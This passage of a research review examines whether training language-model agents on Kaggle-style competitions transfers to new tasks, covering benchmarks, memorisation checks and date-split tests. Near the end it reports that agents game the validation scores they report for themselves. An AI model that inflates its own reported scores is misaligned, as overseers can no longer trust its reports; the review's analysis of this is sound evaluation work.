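Suppose the starting model wins medals in 20% of the image tests, a model trained with image tasks wins them in 50%, and a model trained without image tasks wins them in 38%. The gains are 30 and 18 points, so 60% of the benefit didn't depend on training with images. All three models take the same tests, so differences in difficulty can't distort the comparison as they can with an ordinary transfer ratio.

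MLE-Dojo's list gives the size, metric and subject of each competition, which is enough to sketch several such splits:

| Left out of training | Evaluation tasks available | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data type: all image competitions | 19 of 50 | Some lack an image tag, so a person has to sort them |
| Metric: all contests scored by AUC | 16 of 50 | The data and methods may still be familiar |
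| Size: everything above 1 GB | 15 of 50 | 11 of the 15 are image tasks |
| Series: all Playground contests | 2 of 50, or up to 45 with a new split | Some are too easy to show a gain |

AUC measures only how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, whereas log loss, another common metric, penalizes overconfident probabilities. Splitting tasks by metric therefore tests whether the agent adapts its solution to the scoring rule. Splitting them by size mostly becomes another test on images unless researchers do it within each data type.

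*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a software engineering example closer to this design. A model practised on 1,700 coding tasks and was then tested on six outside benchmarks, grouped by format. Two of the six are versions of the same benchmark, so they were counted as one set of tasks, as sibling competitions should be. The model improved significantly across the five sets, and also across the three that appeared after the researchers had collected the training data (p = 0.004). On tasks that only the trained model solved, the untrained one had typically lost track of requirements, tested too narrowly, broken things that worked before or checked its answer against weak evidence. Avoiding these mistakes would also help in machine learning engineering, but the run didn't use Kaggle competitions.

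### Lessons from video games

Reinforcement learning researchers studied the same question earlier with video games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program, and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. Results were similar on Procgen, a later set of 16 games from the same group, and in some games agents needed about 10,000 levels to close the gap.

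These numbers don't translate directly into competitions, since a language model starts with a lot of knowledge and a CoinRun agent starts with none. Still, they make pools of 134 or 288 competitions look small. Handling new levels is also different from handling new games. An agent that handles unseen CoinRun levels has learned CoinRun, and a model that handles another Playground contest may similarly have learned Playground contests. Adding more tasks from the same families helps with new tasks in those families but may do little for new kinds of task.

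### Training on small artificial tasks

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, which a team at Meta published in April 2026, introduces SandMLE, a method for getting many more tasks by generating them. Its main purpose is speed. The real competitions the team started from average about 4 million samples each, and running a solution took 196 seconds. The generated tasks have only 50 to 200 samples, and a run took 14 seconds.

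Language models in four roles turn a real competition, called the seed, into new tasks:

1. A designer reduces the seed to its structure, such as the data type and number of classes. It then moves the problem to another subject, adds a difficulty such as blur, and sets a hidden rule, label = f(features) + noise.
2. A developer writes a program that creates the data and applies the rule. The program also trains several baseline methods, whose scores set the thresholds that stand in for the human median and the medals.
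3. An engineer writes the grading program.
4. A writer produces the competition description.

In one case, a contest on identifying animals in photographs became a contest on classifying road damage in 147 artificial images. The program draws the road surface and the damage, blurs the images as if they were taken from a moving car, and labels them based on features such as edges and contrast. Automatic checks reject tasks whose code fails or whose thresholds are out of order. The team began with 1,200 task designs and ended with 912 usable tasks, using 848 for training and 64 for validation.

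Each attempt can earn up to 1 point of reward, with 0.1 for following the reasoning format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and up to 0.6 for passing the median, bronze, silver and gold thresholds. A model can therefore earn 40% of the maximum reward without making good predictions.

Training on an invented contest, such as one about road damage, can't reward a model for remembering the winning solution, because none has been published. It is therefore less likely than training on old competitions to teach the model to rely on recalling what won. It can still reward recalling which standard methods suit a small image dataset.

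The 60 seeds came from MLE-bench's medium- and high-complexity groups and its development set, so none is in Lite. Some are still related to Lite tasks, since the medium group includes Plant Pathology 2021 and the second Jigsaw contest, whose earlier editions are in Lite. SandMLE changes the subject and generates synthetic data, so the overlap is smaller than if the model had trained on the related contests themselves.

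On Lite, reinforcement learning on these tasks had the following effect on three Qwen3 models:

| Model | Medals before | Medals after | Medal rate | Relative gain | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 | 13.6% → 22.7% | 67% | 15 → 14 |
| 14B | 4 of 22 | 5 of 22 | 18.2% → 22.7% | 25% | 16 → 17 |
| 30B | 3 of 22 | 6 of 22 | 13.6% → 27.3% | 101% | 15 → 22 |

The gains are small in absolute terms. The 30B model doubled its medal count by winning three more. Even if it kept all its earlier medals, three changes would all be gains by chance one time in eight. The 14B result is even less certain, because the untrained model's separate gold, silver and bronze figures add up to six medals, not four. If six is right, the model won one fewer medal after training.

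After training, the 8B model won more medals from fewer valid submissions, which suggests that its solutions were better. The 30B model improved partly because it made more valid submissions. Before training, a fifth of its valid submissions won medals. At that rate, the seven additional valid submissions would account for 1.4 of its three extra medals.

The Meta team also trained each model to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's recorded work on the 60 seed tasks. Those versions won three, four and five medals. The published improvement of 20% to 67% over imitation is therefore a difference of one or two medals at each model size.

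### The same models in other scaffolds

During training, the models worked in ReAct, a simple loop in which a model reasons, takes an action and reads the result. The Meta team then ran the 14B and 30B models in scaffolds that they hadn't trained in. The table gives medals out of 22 on Lite:

| Model and scaffold | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B in AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
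| 14B in AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30B in AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30B in AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Reinforcement learning helped in three of the four cases and made no difference to the 30B model in AIDE. Moving the untrained 14B model from AIRA to AIDE added four medals, more than training added in any row. The result in AIDE may be weak because the model learned to rely on a tool in the ReAct scaffold that grades each submission, feedback that AIDE doesn't provide.

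The team also tested on 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo, using AIDE and MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, MLE-Agent. The last column of the next table is the HumanRank score divided by the share of valid submissions, which is the average HumanRank score of the valid submissions, assuming that invalid ones count as zero.

| 30B model | Valid submissions | HumanRank score | Score per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
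| MLE-Agent, untrained | 71.0% | 29.1 | 41.0 |
| MLE-Agent, imitation | 17.7% | 7.3 | 41.4 |
| MLE-Agent, reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 38.6 | 46.0 |
| AIDE, untrained | 59.7% | 26.0 | 43.6 |
| AIDE, imitation | 66.1% | 28.1 | 42.6 |
| AIDE, reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 28.7 | 37.1 |

The imitation-trained model's rate of valid submissions fell to 17.7% in MLE-Agent, compared with 83.9% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Yet its few valid submissions ranked about as well as the untrained model's, and in AIDE it submitted valid files more often than the untrained model did. It seems to have kept its knowledge of machine learning but lost the ability to operate MLE-Agent. That scaffold requires a specific command to run code and create a submission, which a model trained to copy recordings from a different scaffold can easily get wrong.

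Reinforcement learning avoided that damage, but it is fairer to compare its results with the untrained model's. The untrained model had a valid submission rate of 71.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it by 12.9 percentage points. It also raised the HumanRank score by 9.4 points, the 32% relative improvement that the team highlights.

In AIDE, the trained 30B model submitted valid files on 48 of the 62 tasks, up from 37, but its HumanRank score rose by only 2.7 points and its score per valid submission fell. The additional tasks may have been harder, so the drop doesn't show that the solutions got worse, but there is no sign that they got better. The 14B model's score per valid submission also fell slightly in both scaffolds. Only the 30B model in MLE-Agent improved on both measures. Ace-30B's gains on Lite, by contrast, came mostly from better solutions.

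Readers also can't confirm that these 62 tasks exclude all 60 seeds. The Meta team calls them additional tasks from broader Kaggle competitions but doesn't list them, and MLE-Dojo contains most of MLE-bench.

### Small competitions in training, larger ones in the test

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), a different team from Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, built their split around size. From each of three categories in MLE-Dojo (tabular, text and image), they selected 20 small competitions, trained on the 15 smallest and held out the other five. They dropped one held-out text task because its grader needed missing software, which left 45 training and 14 held-out competitions. Every held-out task is larger than every training task in its category:

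| Category | Largest training task | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 11 MB | 14–22 MB |
| Text | 486 MB | 0.5–6.6 GB |
| Image | 2.3 GB | 2.5–6.2 GB |

For text, the largest held-out task is more than 13 times the size of the largest training task. For tabular data the ratio is only two, so the tabular tasks require little extrapolation in size. All three data types also appear in both the training and held-out tasks.

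The training list excludes Playground contests, the largest family, but includes the first Jigsaw contest on toxic comments. The held-out set includes the second Jigsaw contest, which has different data and a different metric. Yang and colleagues disclose this pair. More loosely, a training task on apple leaf disease resembles a held-out one on cassava leaf disease.

Their method, World Model RL (WMRL), avoids running most of the code. A language model reads each solution and predicts what would happen. It looks for errors such as missing files, wrong column names or code that would exceed the time limit, and otherwise estimates the quality of the solution. The predicted score is

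r̂ = r + b + ξ,

where r is the real score, b is a systematic error and ξ is random noise. About a tenth of the groups of attempts also run for real. By comparing predicted and real scores, the training program learns a correction for b, and it gives the real runs more weight when the predictions are noisy. The predictor is the same model that the agent started from, so no stronger teacher adds its knowledge.

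Yang and colleagues report HumanRank scores, as percentages, instead of medals, because models this small win medals on only one or two competitions however much they improve elsewhere. Each score averages eight attempts per task:

| Test tasks | 4B before | 4B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tabular | 13.7 | 28.0 | 17.4 | 38.0 |
| Held-out text | 8.0 | 16.1 | 8.1 | 19.4 |
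| Held-out image | 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Average of the three | 7.3 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| DSBench, 60 tasks | 17.1 | 28.8 | 23.9 | 32.8 |

Both models more than doubled their average on the larger held-out competitions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with real execution also raised the averages, to 15.2 and 18.8, so the improvement doesn't depend on the unusual training method. The trained models are still weak in absolute terms. The 9B model's average of 21.6 means it beat about a fifth of the human competitors, and on images it beat only 7%.

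The 9B model gained 20.6 points on tabular tasks but only 4.0 on image tasks, although it had trained on 15 of each. Image tasks may be too hard for a model of this size, or the 20-minute limit on running a solution may affect them more. Yang and colleagues don't report scores on the 45 training tasks, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio. They also don't report valid-submission rates, so we can't separate better solutions from more valid ones.

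Training the 9B model on predicted scores alone still raised its average from 9.6 to 16.1, more than half of the full gain. That reward didn't use the hidden labels of the training competitions, so this part of the gain can't come from fitting them. The model had learned to write code that would pass its own starting version's checks. This suggests that much of the useful learning was avoiding mistakes with files, formats and time limits, which would help on almost any competition.

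The method also reduces the compute needed for a proper leave-one-family-out experiment. Training the 9B model took 349 GPU-hours, compared with 1,174 with real execution. The experiment would need four runs, three that leave out tabular, text and image tasks in turn and a control with a mixed pool of the same size. Together they would take about 1,400 GPU-hours instead of 4,700.

Yang and colleagues also applied WMRL to robot control, where it raised the success rate from 37.4% to 41.2%. They trained a separate robot model, so the result shows that the training method works on another kind of task, but not whether practice on Kaggle tasks helps a robot.

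### From competitions to scientific tasks

Moving from competitions to scientific work is a larger step, since scientific work often has a different format and no leaderboard. *Sage-A1.5*, an October 2026 report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers both competitions and scientific work but doesn't isolate the effect of one on the other.

The laboratory trained several specialist models, called teachers, and combined their skills in a single 35B model. One teacher trained on machine learning competitions, and others trained on science and web search. The combined model then produced its own attempts, and the teacher for each subject guided its choice of words. The competition teacher is almost certainly MLExpert, since its starting model, training stages and Lite scores all match, so its result isn't independent confirmation.

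Comparing Sage-A1.5 with its predecessor, Agents-A1, gives a mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Agents-A1 | Sage-A1.5 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite | 43.9 | 65.2 | +21.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.3 | 44.3 | 0.0 |
| MatTools (code for materials science) | 47.1 | 42.6 | −4.5 |
| ChemCoTBench (chemical reasoning) | 64.0 | 66.5 | +2.5 |
| FrontierScience-Research (research subtasks) | 40.0 | 48.3 | +8.3 |
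| CritPt (research-level physics) | 4.3 | 20.0 | +15.7 |

The large gains on research questions probably came from the science teacher, which was trained on scientific problems rather than competitions. After that training, its score had risen from 0.9% to 25.7% on CritPt and from 2.5% to 70.0% on FrontierScience-Research.

SciCode and MatTools are more informative because they require working code, as competitions do. Neither score improved while the Lite score rose by 21 points. If competition training taught a broad skill in technical programming, these scores might have risen too. The evidence is still weak, because combining the teachers can lose skills as well as add them. On Lite, the combined model scored 7.5 points below the competition teacher. Both tests are also small. The fall on MatTools is about six of 138 subtasks, and a real gain of two or three points could easily go undetected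 on SciCode's 288 subproblems.

One of the report's case studies is closer to ordinary machine learning engineering. Sage-A1.5 had to detect fluorescent spots in nine sets of microscope images. Over eight submissions, it combined a neural network with a classical image filter, adjusted its detection thresholds and changed its training objective, and its improvement score rose from −0.05 to 0.12. Competition practice should help with this kind of work, but there was no run by the starting model for comparison, and the task still supplied a metric and feedback after each submission.

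A direct test would run the competition teacher and its starting model on SciCode and on research-style tasks before any merging. The published results for that teacher cover only MLE-bench Lite. SandMLE and WMRL also test competition-trained models only on Kaggle tasks.

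## Competitions launched after the training cutoff

The tests described so far all used old competitions. A model can't have read the solution to a competition that opened after its training ended. If training on competitions helps as much on these newer competitions as on old ones, remembered solutions can't explain the improvement.

We found no preprint that tests a competition-trained model on competitions launched after its training cutoff. Some researchers have tested general-purpose models on recent competitions, and others have compared old and new problems in medicine and science. Their work shows how such a test can be run and how hard it is to be sure that a competition is new to a model.

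### Setting up the test

A full version of the test has six steps:

1. Save the trained model and its starting model, so that neither can change during the test.
2. List every stage of training and find the latest date from which information could have entered. The latest of these dates is the cutoff.
3. Collect competitions that opened after the cutoff, along with older ones of similar types that were not used in training.
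4. Block internet access while the agents work.
5. Run both models on both sets several times, with the same scaffold, hardware and time limit.
6. Compare the gain on the new competitions with the gain on the old ones.

The second step takes some detective work, as MLExpert shows. Du and colleagues built it from several other organizations' models and data:

| Training stage | Source | Date of the source |
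|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3.6-35B | April 2026 |
| Imitating general coding and tool use | Recordings from the company StepFun | February 2026 |
| Imitating solutions to competitions | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 |
| Imitating scientific experiments | GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max | June and August 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning | Finished Kaggle competitions | Before October 2026 |

A competition that opened in May 2026 would be new to the starting model, but MLExpert could have learned about it from either teacher. Du and colleagues published their results in October, so only competitions that opened after publication are certain to be new to the finished model.

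Using recent competitions offers little protection if an agent can look up their solutions online. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* points out that an agent with web search may find the winners' write-ups for the very competition it is working on. Some agents are designed to search for such material. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that retrieves winning solutions to similar Kaggle tasks. The paper also presents Kompete-bench, a set of recent problems meant to limit the benefit of memorization, which has the same weakness when agents can search the web.

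Blocking the internet prevents the agent from downloading the pretrained networks that many image and text solutions start from. The evaluator can supply a fixed collection of these networks instead. They should all be older than the competitions, because a newer network may have been trained on a competition's data. *CoMind* (2025) raises this risk for MLE-bench, where the test rows often come from Kaggle's public training data.

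Kaggle can score agents' predictions for recent contests. Tan and colleagues ran their agents on 16 finished competitions without contacting Kaggle, then submitted the final predictions and recorded the official score and rank. Kaggle uses the original hidden labels, so the agents and the human teams are scored on the same test set.

### Why the starting model has to take the same test

A trained model will often score lower on new competitions for reasons unrelated to memorization. Chan and colleagues note that progress in machine learning may make old competitions easier, because today's agents have methods that the original competitors lacked. In a 2026 contest, the human teams have those methods too, so work of the same quality earns a lower rank.

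In these invented medal rates, the trained model's score halves for two different reasons:

| | Old competitions | New competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 70% | 35% |
| Starting model, if the new contests are harder for everyone | 40% | 10% |
| Starting model, if training helped only on old contests | 40% | 35% |

If the starting model falls to 10% on the new competitions, training added 30 points on the old competitions and 25 on the new ones, so most of the benefit carried over. If it still scores 35%, training added nothing on the new ones.

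Comparing a trained model with its starting model doesn't correct for every difference between the two test sets, because training can help more with some kinds of task than with others. *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on Kaggle-style tasks from the same starting model as MLExpert. When both models used the same search program, the trained model had a medal rate of 60.6% on MLE-bench Lite, compared with 39.4% for the starting model. Over three runs of the 22 tasks, the trained model won 14 more medals: four on text, four on audio, three on tasks that mix data types, two on images and one on tabular data. A new test set made up mostly of tabular contests could therefore show a small gain even if memory played no part.

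Recent competitions differ in subject from those in Lite. *Assembling Insights* tests mostly on recent competitions, including ones on digitizing heart recordings, detecting aneurysms and predicting commodity prices. An evaluator can reduce this mismatch by pairing each new competition with an older one that has the same data type and a similar kind of output.

### What MLE-bench's memorization checks found

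When Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench in 2024, they couldn't rely on new competitions, so they tested GPT-4o in three ways for signs that it had memorized old ones.

Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o performed better on competitions it was more familiar with. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the researchers measured familiarity as the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token in a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

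MLE-bench rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any inessential text. Over ten runs, GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of competitions with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

Submissions were disqualified if their code was more than 60% similar to public notebooks. No medal-winning submission exceeded that limit. A separate program searched the agents' logs for rule violations, and people who reviewed the flagged runs found none.

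These results make large-scale copying by GPT-4o unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The two medal rates have standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, so their difference has a standard error of about 1.2. Rewriting could have lowered GPT-4o's medal rate by as much as 2.4 points, more than a quarter of its medals, without the drop being clearly detectable.

The checks also can't detect whether a model has only learned habits suited to Kaggle's format. A rewritten task still has a data folder, a metric and a submission file, so such a model would score the same on both versions. The data are also unchanged, and a model might recognize them without the competition's name. The plagiarism check doesn't detect borrowed strategies.

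Researchers would learn more from the rewriting experiment if they repeated it with a competition-trained model and the same model before that training. If training had taught the model to recognize a competition and recall what won, its lead over the earlier version should shrink when the descriptions are disguised. This would be an easy first check because it needs no new competitions.

### Four contests from late 2025 onwards

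*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tests ten models with publicly available weights on four Kaggle competitions with tabular data, the earliest from late October 2025. Pinchuk chose only models whose stated pretraining cutoff came before the competitions opened, and disabled internet access during the runs.

Each model worked in the same coding program with a limit of 4, 10 or 20 minutes. Pinchuk collected five successful runs for every combination of model, contest and time limit, and reported the median score. The best medians at 20 minutes were:

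| Contest | Metric | Best median | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers likely to leave | AUC (higher is better) | 0.928 | GPT OSS 120B |
| Foot traffic in Würzburg shops | Error (lower is better) | 0.0655 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
| Playground Series, season 5, episode 10 | Error (lower is better) | 0.0562 | GLM-4.6 |
| Playground Series, season 6, episode 1 | Error (lower is better) | 8.70 | MiniMax-M2.1 |

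MiniMax-M2.1 had the best overall score. On the season 5 Playground contest, many models scored within a few ten-thousandths of one another, which makes them hard to tell apart. On other tasks, some models' results varied widely between runs. On foot traffic, for example, GLM-4.7-Flash had a median error of 0.108 at 20 minutes, and the middle half of its runs ranged from 0.070 to 0.222.

The benchmark shows that models can build working solutions for recent contests within minutes. It has no older contests for comparison, so it can't show whether models do worse on recent ones. In each setting, the best of the ten models gets an overall score of 1 and the worst gets 0, so the scores could stay the same even if all ten did much worse on unfamiliar contests. The benchmark also doesn't compare any of the ten with its own starting model, so the results don't measure the effect of competition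 training.

Two other choices make the benchmark a narrower test of skill. The 20-minute instructions steer the agent towards XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, so the agent has less to decide for itself. The medians also include only successful runs, so a model that often fails can still get a high performance score. A separate success rate accounts for the failures.

### Stated cutoffs and release dates

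The cutoff dates in TML-bench cover pretraining only. Five of the ten models came out in December 2025, after the first contest had opened. MiniMax-M2.1 has a stated cutoff of 25 June 2025 but was released on 23 December. Its developers could have used newer material in later training stages, and the stated cutoff wouldn't reflect it.

Those later stages can include training on Kaggle competitions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a program that crawls Kaggle for competitions, including Playground and community contests, and converts them into tasks in the style of MLE-bench. An agent then solves the tasks, and the models train on recordings of its work. Such a crawler can collect a contest that ended last month, even if the model's pretraining data are much older.

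For a model with public weights, the release date is a safer guide than the stated training cutoff because later data can't affect a saved copy. By this rule, the five TML-bench models released by the end of September 2025 could not have trained on any of the four contests. For the other five, training can be ruled out only on the last contest, which opened Kaggle's 2026 Playground season after all ten models were out. MiniMax-M2.1 had the lowest error on that contest at 20 minutes, so its good results don't all depend on contests that its developers could have seen.

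Release dates are less useful for models that a company hosts and updates under the same name. Evaluators then need a dated version and the company's assurance that it will not change.

### Recent contests that ended before the model came out

*AutoMind* (Luo, Ou and colleagues, 2026) added two newer competitions to its tests because the models had probably seen most of MLE-bench in pretraining. One, from the KDD Cup 2024, involves matching academic papers to the right authors. The other, BELKA, from NeurIPS 2024, involves predicting which small molecules bind to certain proteins.

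AutoMind is a scaffold that gives a model advice from research papers and from 3,237 forum posts about 455 Kaggle competitions. It filters out posts about the competition at hand. Luo and colleagues compared it with AIDE, averaging three runs:

| Scaffold and model | Author matching (AUC) | BELKA (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o3-mini | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| AutoMind, o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.44 |
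| AIDE, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| AutoMind without the advice, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| AutoMind, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so none of the agents did well at author matching. On BELKA, the advice doubled AutoMind's score with DeepSeek-V3. In one run, AutoMind found two older papers on how drugs bind to proteins and built a neural network based on their ideas, while AIDE used a simple tree-based method.

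Both contests are from 2024, but the versions of o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in these tests date from January and March 2025. The contests are newer than most of MLE-bench, but either model's training data may include them. The tests also compare scaffolds, and none of the models was trained on competitions as part of the study.

*AutoKaggle* (2024) used a clearer date split. It tested GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, on contests that began before that month and on others that began in 2024 or later. It included older contests only if they had at least 500 participants, so the two groups could differ in popularity as well as age. It also didn't compare the model with an earlier version, so a difference in scores could come from either the difficulty of the contests or the model's memory of the older ones.

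### Old and new problems in other fields

Code-generation benchmarks have long used date splits, testing models only on problems published after their training cutoff. Two benchmarks from February 2026 apply the idea in medicine and science, with different results.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases. For each model, it compared the score on all the cases with the score on those published after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the cutoff was unknown. Thirty-two models scored lower on the newer cases. The largest drop, for Kimi-K2, was 3.99%.

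The full collection includes the newer cases, so this comparison understates the difference between old and new cases. If half the cases were new to a model, the gap between its performance on old and new cases would be twice the reported drop. Memorization is one possible explanation, but a model may also fail on a recent case because it doesn't know about a new treatment. The newer cases may also be harder, which would affect most of the 38 models in the same direction.

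*FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover the findings of published research. It labels each task's difficulty without using the agents' scores, then compares results on papers from before and after a model's training cutoff within each difficulty level. The cutoffs were June 2024 for o4-mini and September 2024 for GPT-5. Agents did not do consistently better on the older papers. This rules out a strong effect of memorization, but the groups were small and the cutoff dates approximate, so a modest effect is still possible.

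Neither benchmark shows how large the effect would be for competition-trained models. Training on old competitions may reward recall, so these models could have a larger gap between old and new problems than either benchmark found.

### How much a new contest shares with old ones

A contest can open after the cutoff and still use old data. Hosts sometimes reuse a public dataset or generate new rows that resemble one, so the model may have been trained on dozens of notebooks about nearly the same problem. Bank customer churn, one of the four subjects in TML-bench, is a common teaching example, and the name of the foot traffic contest ends in "2.0", which suggests an earlier edition. Checking dates and blocking internet access don't detect either kind of overlap, so an evaluator also has to search for older datasets with the same columns and read the host's description of where the data came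 from.

A competition launched after the training cutoff may use a dataset the model practised on years earlier. This is more likely now that training pools include tasks built from public datasets. The pool for *Frontis-MA1*, for example, has 5,758 tasks built from Kaggle's public datasets and competitions.

Solutions can also carry over from one edition of a competition to the next. *Assembling Insights* gives the example of two contests in which AI models solve olympiad mathematics problems. The second contest's description says that it builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winner. A model trained on material about the first contest would have a head start on the second, even if the second opened after the model's training cutoff.

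Lessons from less closely related competitions can also help. In the same study, an agent worked on 12 competitions using advice drawn from the winning solutions to 148 others, excluding any source that the test competitions could have influenced. The agent's average normalized score rose by 123.9%, and it improved on all 12 tasks when it could look up the advice as needed. On an energy forecasting task, every run with advice beat the best run without it, although none of the related competitions involved energy.

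A gain on new competitions would show that the model didn't need the solutions to those particular contests, but the model could still be drawing on what won in similar ones. Human experts do the same, and it is useful when new problems resemble old competitions. It may be much less useful for problems with no close match on Kaggle.

### A limited supply

Few suitable contests open each year. Bönisch and Losaria count about 10,000 Kaggle competitions in total, but only 418 in the two main categories with prizes of at least $10,000, or about 28 a year over 15 years. *Assembling Insights* started from 173 competitions launched since 2020, about 30 a year, that involved training a model and had a self-contained gold-medal solution. MLE-bench screened more strictly and has 75 competitions from about 14 years of Kaggle, roughly five a year.

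Including Playground and community contests would make the set much larger but less novel, because they are the contests most likely to resemble old ones.

A fresh set of contests also goes out of date quickly. Pinchuk's paper is dated 4 March 2026, and Qwen3.6, the starting model for both MLExpert and Frontis-MA1, came out about a month later, in April. All four contests had opened by then, so by the release-date rule TML-bench can't serve as a fresh test for either model. Evaluators would need to keep collecting new contests and report results by date, because models will soon be released after every contest on a fixed list has opened.

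*CoMind* entered eight contests while they were still running, which avoids some of this delay but creates other difficulties.

### Testing a competition-trained model

Du and colleagues did test MLExpert outside Kaggle, and one of those tests contains a small date split. They asked MLExpert and its starting model each to write a scaffold that helps a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, solve problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Both developed their scaffolds on the 2025 problems. Du and colleagues then measured the small model's accuracy on three other years:

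| AIME year | With the starting model's scaffold | With MLExpert's scaffold | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.9% | 43.3% | 24.4 |
| 2024 | 28.9% | 43.3% | 14.4 |
| 2026 | 22.2% | 44.4% | 22.2 |

The version of GPT-4.1-nano used here dates from April 2025, so it can't have seen the 2026 problems. The gain on these problems was about as large as on the older ones, so it didn't depend on the small model remembering answers. But the problems were new only to the small model. MLExpert's job was to design a scaffold, and it could have read about many such designs. Each large model also produced only one scaffold, so luck may account for part of the difference.

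MLExpert also matched or beat the published result on seven of ten scientific tasks, compared with four for its starting model. Those tasks come from papers that were already public, and MLExpert had been trained on similar tasks from other papers. The result is evidence of skill beyond Kaggle competitions, but it doesn't measure performance on new competitions.

Frontis-MA1 is a good candidate for the full test. Its developers released the weights and the search program in July 2026, and the starting model is public, so outsiders can run both models under identical conditions. The developers also trained a second model, with 30 billion parameters, from a different starting model, and its medal rate on Lite rose from 34.9% to 53.0%. Both trained models and their starting models could be compared on the same new contests. At about 28 larger contests a year, roughly ten will have opened between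 the release and early December 2026, although some will probably still be running then.

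## Entering live competitions

Evaluators can enter an agent in a new competition while the competition is still running. At that point nobody has published a winning solution, and the top teams are usually keeping their best code to themselves. The host holds the private test labels, so neither the agent nor its developers can tune to them. Kaggle also ranks the agent against people who face the same deadline and can use the same modern methods, unlike the teams on an old leaderboard.

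No model trained on Kaggle-style tasks appears to have entered a live Kaggle contest on its own by early December 2026. Du and colleagues tested MLExpert offline, and *Frontis-MA1* also tested its models offline. The live results so far involve general-purpose models or a different kind of contest. They show fairly well what AI systems can do on new problems, but not how much training on Kaggle-style tasks adds.

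### Public rank and final rank

Kaggle mixes the test rows for its public and private leaderboards and releases them without labels, so entrants predict every row without knowing which score it counts towards. A team that submits often can still tune its model to the public rows. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which the team leading the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that Kaggle makes such tuning harder by limiting how often teams can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores.

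Large drops like these turn out to be unusual. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. For each submission f, they compared the error on the two parts of the test set:

gap(f) = private error − public error.

A team that has tuned to the public rows should have a positive gap. The gaps should scatter around zero if no team has done this and the split is random.

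In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within 2 percentage points of zero and about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but all five had unusual test sets. One had a non-random split, one used data from only seven people, and three had a public or private test set of 209 rows or fewer. Among the top 10% of submissions, which are the most likely to be overfitted, the effect was typically about one percentage point of accuracy or less. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

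Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis, because nearly tied teams can change places by chance even if nobody has overfitted.

Agents have a similar problem even without a leaderboard. On MLE-bench, an agent sets aside some of the training data as a validation set and submits the solution that scores best on it. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7% with a better combination of search strategy and code-editing steps. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), they also found that choosing the final submission by its test score, which a real entrant can't do, would raise medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents gaming the scores they report for themselves and using the same validation set both to guide the search and to pick the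 final solution. Bugs can also inflate validation scores.

The loss of 9 to 13 points isn't directly comparable to the one point that Roelofs and colleagues found, because the first is a change in medals and the second a change in accuracy. A fraction of a point of accuracy can decide a medal. Choosing by test score would also help an agent that hadn't overfitted, since some of its dozens of equally good solutions would do better on the test set by luck, and this method would pick one of them. The 9 to 13 points are therefore the most that better final choices could recover, and overfitting accounts for only part of that.

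For a live entry, the private rank after the deadline is the one to report, because a public rank from the middle of a contest may partly reflect tuning to the public leaderboard, and many rivals haven't finished their entries by then.

### CoMind's eight contests

The fullest live results for an autonomous system come from *CoMind*, which tests a scaffold of the same name that divides the work among several agents. An analyser reads public notebooks and discussions, an idea proposer suggests approaches, and up to four coding agents build them in parallel. An evaluator scores the results on validation data whose labels the coding agents cannot see. All the agents ran on the April 2025 version of o4-mini, a general-purpose model. CoMind had up to 24 hours and one GPU for each contest, and its developers submitted its predictions to eight Kaggle contests that were still open.

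The last column of this table applies Kaggle's medal thresholds to CoMind's rank, although Kaggle doesn't award medals in every contest.

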